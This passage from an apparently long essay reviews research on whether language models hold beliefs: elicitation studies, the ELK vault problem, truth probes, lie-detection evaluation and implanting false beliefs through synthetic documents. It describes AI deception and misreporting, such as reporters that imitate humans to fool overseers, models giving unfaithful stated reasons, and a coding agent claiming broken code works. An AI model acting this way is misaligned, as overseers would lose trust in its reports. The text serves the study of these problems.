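Smolin and Wilder seem undecided about whether the weaker models have beliefs. At one point they suggest that even these models have degrees of belief but convert them badly into stated probabilities and decisions. However, they conclude that early models are not necessarily well described as having beliefs. Interpretationism allows this vagueness, since it requires only that prediction be good enough.

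The researchers do not claim to have settled what belief is, and they grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Each of their cases involves one yes-or-no unknown and one decision, so the results might not extend to long tasks. The results also do not establish that models form or revise beliefs as people do.

The sceptic can argue, with good reason, that a short program would pass the kidney test almost perfectly. It could calculate a risk score from a patient's age, hypertension and diabetes, report it as a probability, and compare it with whatever threshold the question implied. One reply is that this program could not play Werewolf, whereas the models showed the same pattern in three unrelated domains. That makes a model a stronger candidate for belief than the program, but it does not explain why the program's score would not count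 as a belief about the patient. An interpretationist can accept that it does, much as an epistemic logician accepts that a thermostat knows the room is at 20 degrees or lower.

A more deflationary account of the strong models' success is also possible. Nearly every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so a capable model might have been consistent because it carefully estimated a probability and applied the prompt's rule, sixteen times on the same data. The similarity of those estimates would still need explaining, but the belief might exist only while the model is working on the question.

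### What holds the belief

If a belief can form while a model is answering, it is unclear what holds that belief. One candidate is the model itself, meaning its fixed weights. Another is an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder cite recent philosophical work that also considers candidates in between, such as the model while it plays a particular persona. The choice has practical consequences. If the hospital assistant has retrieved the old directory in one conversation and the email about Dr Wynne in another, it will give different answers about who heads cardiology, although its weights are the same in both.

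To test the first two candidates, Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about the unknown in each case five separate times, then asked it for a probability five times from each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases per domain, this produced 750 answers per domain from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So two instances that had read the same patient's details could reach different opinions because they had reasoned differently.

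They then compared predictions across branches. An observer who saw a model's reports after one piece of reasoning could predict its decisions after different reasoning better than chance, but usually less well than its decisions after the same reasoning. They conclude that it will sometimes be useful to attribute different beliefs to different instances of one model.

The figure of one half is a share of the variation and does not show how large the variation is. If all 25 answers about a patient lay between 10 and 14 per cent, half of the variation would not matter to a doctor, but if they lay between 10 and 60 per cent, it would matter a great deal which instance she had consulted. Also, neither model was among the strongest in the study, and the main test suggests that separate instances of the strongest models mostly agree. That test used the answers of some instances to predict those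 of others, which could work well only if the instances had similar beliefs.

Whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single instance seems best decided by what the belief is about. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is in the weights, so one can attribute that belief to the model. An opinion about Jamie in a game of Werewolf depends on the transcript and the reasoning that followed, so it belongs to the instance. Epistemic logic leads to the same division, since an assistant's local state during a conversation includes the conversation. Someone who considers the model the believer in both cases could object that a person who reaches different conclusions on different days is still one believer. But a person carries earlier conclusions forward, while two instances of a model do not share theirs.

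The experiment did not vary the persona. A model told to play a man who thinks the earth is flat may report a low probability that the earth is round and accept bets on the same basis. The hidden number would describe the character's opinion very well, and on the interpretationist view this gives some reason to say that the character has the belief. But an investigator would learn little from it about what the model would do once it stopped playing the role. The same difficulty arises with Flint's deceptive vacuum cleaner, which might keep up one consistent pretence through all sixteen prompts.

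Whether there is a contradiction can also depend on whether the beliefs are attributed to the model or to a single instance of it. If Llama 3 gave its conflicting answers about mammals and platypuses in separate conversations, then no single instance held both, and only the model as a whole failed the test.

### Saying something and not believing it

Whether a model understands talk about belief is a separate question, which can be tested with a well-known sentence from philosophy. G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may be true, since rain often falls without a given person believing it. It is absurd to say because someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does.

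In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models, with and without written reasoning. They gave each of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: an ordinary one ("but that's okay"), Moore's ("but I don't believe that") and a contradiction ("but it isn't"). The models judged whether a woman named Robin made sense when she sincerely said each sentence. Overall, they accepted the ordinary sentences most often, then Moore's, then the contradictions, the same order in which people rank them.

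The models were doing more than recognising familiar wording. Rewording the second half of Moore's sentence, or inserting material in the middle, did not make them more willing to accept it. They became more willing when Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added her own comment, since someone who reads a line aloud does not vouch for it. With reasoning switched on, this change raised acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the ordinary sentence.

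Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models make these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described twelve situations Robin might be in and had each model rate how likely she was to say various things in each. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and had it rate how likely each situation was. If a model interprets Robin by considering what she would say, the two sets of ratings should be consistent, so it should not infer a situation in which it rated her unlikely to say those words.

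The models' ratings were often inconsistent. In one case, Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, and it is safe, but she believes it isn't. Most of the models rated her likely to say that it is not safe, and ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when told that she had said that sentence, they accepted her situation as a possible explanation. With reasoning switched on, the models made this kind of error in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations where it was possible, depending on the model family, compared with 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning.

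Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about certain sentences. The models' written reasoning gives this some support, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, however, that such texts may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The mismatch may have a more innocent explanation. Someone who hears a strange remark looks for a situation that would make sense of it, and may settle on one in which few people would choose those words. People might show the same mismatch, but the comparison with human judgements covers only the ranking of the three sentences. The result is evidence that the models lack a unified account of what speakers do, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand "believe", since they used the word correctly in most of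 the tests. It is not evidence about whether the models have beliefs of their own, because every question was about Robin.

### When the user is wrong

In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues asked 15 models questions of the form "I believe that P. Do I believe that P?" The correct answer is yes whether or not P is true, because a belief can be false. The models often answered incorrectly when P was false. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions.

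*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a summary from the publisher, Nature Asia, gives average results for two groups of models. The newer group consists of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Task | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming true statements | 84.8% correct | 91.1% correct |
| Rejecting false statements | 71.5% correct | 91.5% correct |
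| Acknowledging "I believe that P" when P is false rather than true | 38.6% less likely | 34.3% less likely |
| Acknowledging "Mary believes that P" when P is false rather than true | 15.5% less accurate | 1.6% less accurate |

The published article's title states that models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact, but the last two rows of the table suggest a narrower conclusion. The newer models handled Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones, so they can evidently use "believes" correctly of someone who is mistaken. They had trouble when the mistaken person was the user, and Nature Asia reports that they tended to correct the user's facts instead of answering the question. A habit of correcting false statements, which developers have reasons to encourage, would produce this pattern. A model that confused belief with truth should also have done badly on Mary's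 false beliefs, as the older models did to some extent.

On this reading, the newer models fail in conversation rather than in understanding, but the failure can still do harm. For example, a psychiatrist who types in a patient's delusion in the patient's own words needs the assistant to recognise that the patient believes it. The models in the study are now old, and later ones may not fail this way. But the study illustrates how badly a test can mislead when it uses one wording to measure a whole concept. The fill-in-the-blank test that Fierro and colleagues criticised had the same fault.

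### Stated reasons and actual choices

Ingrid could have cited good evidence for her belief even though a black cat had caused it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for the same difference between the reason given and the actual cause in language models' decisions. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

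To find out which attributes had actually influenced each model's choices, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to its choices on 400 problems. The formula multiplies the difference between the options on each attribute by a weight, then adds the results to get a total that determines the probability of choosing one option over the other. For example, the weights might be 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. If drug A is better by one level on efficacy and two on safety, but worse by one on adherence, the contributions are 1.5, 2 and −0.5. The total is 3, which means about a 95 per cent chance of choosing A. The attribute with the largest contribution, here safety, counts as the driver of the choice.

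The study tested the formulas on 100 new problems, with versions about drugs, public policies and software. It used four small models, each with and without extended reasoning. The formulas predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the attribute that the model named matched the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of these matches could be due to chance. At most three of the four attributes can favour a choice, so when the formula had predicted the choice, a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would match the driver at least a third of the time.

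Extended reasoning improved the match for three of the four model families in every version of the task, and made it worse for the fourth. GPT-5-mini with reasoning scored 85.2 per cent on policies, while GPT-5-nano without it scored 36.8 per cent on software. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the drug's packaging, the models almost never named it, which suggests that they were not just naming attributes at random.

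The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0 per cent of the time when the two largest contributions were nearly equal and 11.0 per cent of the time when they were furthest apart, so some of the mismatch comes from close cases. "Most important" is also ambiguous. A model that named efficacy in the example above would count as wrong, although a one-level difference in efficacy influences it more than a one-level difference in safety.

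A further experiment suggests that at least part of the gap is real. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named attribute and the driver differed, and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent. The formula, fitted only to past choices, was therefore the better guide to what the choice depended on. But the named attribute often had a real influence too, so the stated reasons were not entirely invented.

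Freedman and Toni use "superficial belief" for a stable local pattern of choice that the model can only partly describe. "Belief" may be the wrong word, because a weight on safety measures how much the model favours safe drugs, which is closer to a preference. Their study therefore does not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a strong model's stated probability is a good guide to its decisions. A model may report accurately how likely something is but not why it acted as it did, as is often true of people.

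If a model's stated reasons match the causes of its choices only about three times in five, an inspector who checks those reasons will often be checking the wrong ones. This is a problem for the view that justification consists in reasons the agent can state, at least when the view is applied to small models of this generation. Llama 3's answers about platypuses counted as justified on the same kind of evidence.

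A reliabilist would ignore the stated reasons and test whether the hidden numbers are calibrated. Smolin and Wilder's data would allow this, because they include the truth about every case, such as which patients had kidney disease. But their own test is different. Suppose a model gave the healthiest patients the highest numbers, then reported, screened and bet accordingly. Its answers would be as predictable as those of a model with sound medical judgement. By the interpretationist standard, its beliefs would be just as definite, though nearly all of them would be unjustified.

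They did use the truth about each case for one check. If a model's decisions reflected information about a patient that its hidden number lacked, those decisions would help predict the disease even for an observer who already knew the number. They found that the decisions of the most capable models added very little. The hidden number seems to contain nearly all the relevant information, good or bad, that such a model acts on.

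A model could do well on all of these tests and still be right by luck. The hospital assistant with the old directory would give consistent answers about the third floor however the visitor phrased the question. It would name the directory as its source, and removing the directory would change its answer. Its record up to Monday would be excellent. Researchers could discover that it does not know where the head of cardiology works only by changing the facts about the hospital while leaving the directory alone, and none of these studies did anything comparable.

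## Which notion each alignment task needs

Such an experiment would help someone deciding whether to send visitors to the third floor based on the assistant's answer, but not someone who suspects the assistant of lying. An assistant that sincerely repeats an old directory isn't lying, whether its answer is false, true by luck, or knowledge. A notion of knowledge or belief that suits one task may therefore be too strict or too weak for another.

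### The guarded vault

One task is to get a system to report what it has learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a camera and many moving parts. Nobody can work out how to operate all the parts, so an AI system does it. One component, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a person.

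Some of these sequences stop thieves, but others let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the predicted video looks just as good. The predictor could hardly predict that the camera would still show a diamond unless it had represented the swap somewhere in its calculations. The problem is to extract that information from the predictor.

An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions in English. People can supply the right answers when they can tell what happened, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when people can't tell. However, two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's model into human terms. If the predictor represents what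 is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and says whether it is in the vault or in a robber's pack. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
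| The thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief leaves a convincing fake | A diamond | Yes | No |

The training examples exclude cases like the fake because human labellers would label them wrongly. If such a case is included with the wrong label, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, but they found a counterexample to each one they tried. In one method, a person operates the vault, tampers with it in a way that would fool an onlooker, and labels the result correctly. A reporter that imitates the onlooker would get this case wrong, but one that imitates the best possible human investigator would get it right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

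Another method is to look for odd patterns in the reporter's answers. Suppose an action looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera in a way that only the predictor can model. Given that action, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent and the chance that the vault protects the diamond at 1 per cent, independently, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the action thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally unlikely, so whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator gives each a probability of about half. Over all cases, it gives each about 25 per cent and almost never both together, whereas independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator's answers don't show this pattern, so one could penalise reporters whose answers do. But a reporter could also learn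 to find and disguise these patterns, perhaps with less computation than honest translation requires.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the simpler idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator answers "yes" for both the diamond and the fake. But a reporter could earn that reward by answering randomly. More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposed training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is, so that in deployment it can be asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator. Nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so this too depends on how the model generalises from cases people can judge.

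### Proceeding without a definition

A direct translator passes on the predictor's mistakes. If a thief's fake fools the predictor too, the honest answer is that the diamond is still there. So although the problem is called "eliciting latent knowledge", an honest reporter should say what the system believes.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless speak of what a system "knows", and they need the word for a different purpose, which is to decide when a training method has failed. They have no formal definition and do not expect one until somebody solves the problem. Instead, they list signs that a system gave a bad answer while knowing a better one. Suppose the reporter says that the diamond is there when it is gone. Among the signs are these:

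- The question is about something definite in the world, and the two possible answers are clearly different.
- The diamond's location has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The system can predict how people use words such as "diamond" and "room".
- Some feature of its computation reliably varies with the diamond's location, and it predicts the video better because of this.
- Its prediction succeeded because the diamond was gone, and would have done much worse if the diamond had still been there.

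The last two signs combine ideas from several definitions of knowledge: a correlation with the world, usefulness for a goal, and a dependence on what would have happened otherwise. They also reintroduce truth as a requirement, because the withheld answer has to be correct. This requirement makes sense for judging failures, because a predictor that the fake has fooled has no better answer for a reporter to extract.

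They do not claim that any of these signs is necessary for knowledge, and they leave disputes to human judgement. They defend this by pointing out that every method they had considered fails in cases where hardly anyone would doubt that the system knew better, so a theory of knowledge would add nothing to those refutations.

A clear case can refute a method even without a definition. But if a method survived such cases, nobody could prove that it works, because there would be no exact statement to prove. The researchers also admit that they cannot test for these signs in an arbitrary system, so an engineer could not check a trained network for them.

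Because it lacks a definition of knowledge, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* limits the problem to giving right answers to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. In one of its examples, Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines have influenced his neurons in a way that looks random to people. A reporter may attribute this to chance. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris", a reporter must not say that he answered this way because he learned it at school. The restriction does little harm when the question is where a diamond is, but it leaves out manipulation too subtle for people to recognise, which the researchers hope to handle by other means.

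### Reading beliefs from activations

An investigator might skip the reporter and look for beliefs in the network's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes a text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes these values as input. Training one normally requires examples with known answers, which is a problem if the aim is to learn things people don't know.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to train a probe without answers. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". If the probe gives these statements probabilities p and q, training minimises

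(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its opposite. The second is small if the probe assigns a much higher probability to one of them than to the other. Across several models and sets of questions, the resulting probes were on average about 4 per cent more accurate than the models' own answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* still cites the work as evidence that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it.

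Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many features other than truth satisfy these conditions. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a hospital, a probe can give the "yes" statement probability 1 and the "no" statement probability 0 when the question has that feature, and do the reverse when it doesn't. This probe meets both conditions perfectly, but its output doesn't indicate which statement is true. Real probes failed in similar ways. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the probe often learned to detect the word. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe's output tended to match her opinion, much as a human simulator's would.

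In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) went back to using known answers. They pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible but incorrect one, and define how well a model knows the fact as the share of pairs in which some scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A score of 1 is perfect knowledge. For example, two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, and if the method ranks five of them correctly, the score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

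The scoring method can be external or internal. An external method uses only the probabilities of the model's outputs, such as how likely the model is to write the answer or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method was a probe trained on other questions. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method scores higher than every external one.

The study tested three small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another model marked the answers. The probe found more knowledge than any external method tested, by a relative average of 40 per cent, though the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above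 every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

It is less clear that the model believes those answers. Information that never affects what a model writes fails Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. Here, a linear probe can use the information, but the rest of the model apparently does not, at least when it answers questions. There is also no reason to think the model deliberately conceals facts such as a musician's record label, as the word "hidden" suggests. This makes it harder to catch lies by comparing a model's statements with a probe's output, because the two can disagree when the model has merely failed to produce an answer that the probe can find.

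### Telling a lie from an error

Calling a false statement a lie requires a claim about what the speaker believed. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief in a way that can be applied to a machine without examining its internals. On their definition, an agent believes P if it acts as though it had observed that P is true, and would act differently if it had observed that P is false. For example, the hospital assistant would give the same answer it gives now if it could see that the head of cardiology's office was on the third floor, and would answer "second" if it saw the office on the second floor. So it believes that the office is on the third floor. On their account, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes that person to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe.

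Judging whether an assistant tried to deceive requires only a notion of belief and some account of what the assistant intends. The belief need not be true or justified. An assistant that says something it believes is false has still tried to deceive, even if the statement happens to be true. Gettier cases and the quality of the assistant's sources make no difference.

Applying the definition means finding out what an agent would do if it observed P and nothing else changed. The easy way to do this with a language model is to write P into the prompt, but the model may treat that text as evidence, as an instruction or as the start of a story.

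Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this ambiguity is holding back the whole field. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector for it requires clear examples of both deception and honesty, which they argue researchers do not yet have.

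Some behaviour that looks deceptive is closer to a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical could help distinguish the two. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably has no view about what Alice will believe.

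Other examples may be fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it wrote the reply as a scene in a story, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt most probably had, it very often suggested a researcher in AI safety or machine learning. The model may be like an actor, who doesn't deceive the audience by saying false things on stage.

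A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it kept to this identity unless they gave it convincing evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, it almost always identified itself as Gemini when told to stop role-playing and describe itself. The researchers argue that Gemini was not just obeying when it kept to the Qwen identity, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed its belief, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest error, although an investigator who knew the truth might label it a lie.

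A model's identity is an unusual subject because nothing in an ordinary conversation contradicts the prompt's description of it. But the researchers' point about inferring beliefs is more general. Animals' wants are fairly predictable, so you can often infer what an animal believes from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. In a pure conversation, the model also does nothing but say things, so there may be no separate action that could show its words to be insincere.

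### Implanting a belief

One way around the difficulty would be to implant a belief in a model and then teach the model to lie about it, so that researchers would know the right label. This works only if the model acquires the belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measured how deeply models hold such implanted beliefs. It used 24 false claims, from an invented decision by a golfer, through the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, to the blatant falsehood that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, with one claim implanted at a time.

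The study compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second, mechanistic editing, altered the network components associated with a fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

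A deep belief should affect related tasks, survive challenges and look like other beliefs inside the network. To test for the false belief that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, for example, the researchers asked models to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the models they had been trained on a falsehood and should answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

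| Method | Affects related tasks? | Survives challenges? | Looks like other beliefs inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly | No | No |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | No | Mostly no |
| Invented documents | Mostly | Yes, unless the claim is blatantly false | Yes, unless the claim is blatantly false |

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried a compromise between prompting and training. It trained models to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models abandoned the beliefs when challenged over several turns. Beliefs from training on 10,000 documents about a single fact held up better.

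Survival under challenge is a questionable sign of belief. A person who gives up a false belief when shown a contradiction did believe it, and is more reasonable than one who keeps it. The measure does make sense for comparing implanted claims with facts the model learned in the ordinary way, as Slocum and colleagues do. Their prompts may have produced only shallow beliefs because they contradicted what the model had learned about the world, whereas Gemini may have held on to the claim that it was Qwen because it had little with which to check its own identity.

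The comparison inside the network is also informative, because all the implanted claims were meant to be false. If a probe that separates true statements from false ones classifies an implanted falsehood as true, it must be responding to what the model accepts rather than to what is true. This helps with detecting lies, but it also means that no such probe can detect knowledge, since knowledge requires truth.

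### When to rely on an answer

Someone deciding whether to act on a system's answer needs the notion of justification, because they can assess beforehand either the reasons for the answer or the track record of the method that produced it. Honesty is not enough, since a baker who asked the model about cakes would get a sincere, well-defended and wrong answer. Truth would be enough, but the person doesn't yet know whether the answer is true, and a correct answer last time may have been luck.

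Solving the vault problem would supply only part of this. Suppose the predictor is right about the diamond in 99 per cent of cases, and a reporter translates it faithfully in 98 per cent. The reporter's answer is then true in at least 97 per cent of cases. Even a perfect reporter would give a false answer in the 1 per cent of cases where the predictor is wrong.

A good record can also mislead when a system searches for actions that will be approved. Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans for the vault. Ten protect the diamond, 30 replace it with a perfect fake, and the rest visibly lose it. A human simulator is wrong only about the 30, so it is right about 99.7 per cent of all plans. But it answers "yes" to 40 plans, and only ten of those are safe. The system will carry out one of the 40, so the relevant figure is 25 per cent. Even when the simulator's "yes" is true, it would have given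 the same answer if a fake were on the pedestal. The user needs something close to Nozick's sensitivity condition, which is much stricter than high average accuracy. Calibration over all plans would not help, because it is also an average.

When nobody can check the answers that matter, the reasons behind them become more important. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. For example, people expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. One could confirm that the answers match this expectation by running the system many times. But one might also find two strongly connected neurons that represent the diamond's presence at those two times. The translator's answers would be consistent because the predictor contains structures like this one, while the simulator's would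 be consistent because it searches for a consistent explanation of the video. This difference would give people a reason to trust the translator and not the simulator, even on questions they couldn't check. However, the researchers admitted that they could not yet say what a "reason" was in this sense.

When the stakes are lower, a measured record of accuracy is often enough. Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 1,000 answers to each question, and its choices were a relative 12 per cent more accurate than the models' default answers. A user who only wants to know who wrote a book can rely on the probe's choices without deciding whether the model knew the answer.

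### Whether a definition has to come first

Researchers working on these tasks disagree about how much they must settle before they can test anything. Smith and colleagues make the best case for first settling what counts as belief and deception. Suppose a test set contains 100 supposed lies, of which 40 are really role-play or honest errors. A perfect lie detector would flag 60 and appear to miss the other 40. A crude detector that responded to any statement the researchers thought false would flag all 100 and appear better. More data labelled the same way would not correct the ranking. Farquhar and colleagues similarly show that a probe can fulfil its training conditions perfectly and still detect the wrong thing.

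However, Christiano and colleagues made progress by considering only clear cases, and Smolin and Wilder found that one inferred degree of belief predicts a capable model's answers to many differently worded questions. On the interpretationist view, a belief is whatever makes such predictions work, so their test already tests for belief, and defining belief first would add little. Researchers also discovered, without waiting for philosophers to agree, that implanted beliefs can be deep or shallow.

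The two sides are closer than they seem, because Smith and colleagues share the interpretationist view. They object that such predictions have been easiest to check in the cases where they matter least. Asking a model about something in several ways usually reveals what it believes, but a model that is keeping up a lie will give consistent false answers. An investigator must then infer its belief from its behaviour in other situations, where its beliefs may be different. Implanting the belief does not avoid this problem, because researchers still have to check that the model acquired it.

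A working test seems to be enough when the system has no reason to mislead, as with questions about who wrote a book. A lie detector also needs a way to label clear cases without relying on the detector or the model's word, but it does not need a definition of knowledge. Ward and colleagues' definition could provide such labels for systems that act as well as talk. If a coding agent reports that a program works but takes steps that make sense only if the program is broken, its actions show what it believes. Smith and colleagues see promise in such settings, but warn that realistic behaviour has more possible explanations than behaviour in a simple test.

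Some cases would remain unclear under any test. After training on invented documents, one of Slocum and colleagues' models used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The question of which response shows what the model really believes may have no answer. A user should treat the model as believing the false law when relying on it to calculate orbits, but not when relying on it to check a textbook.
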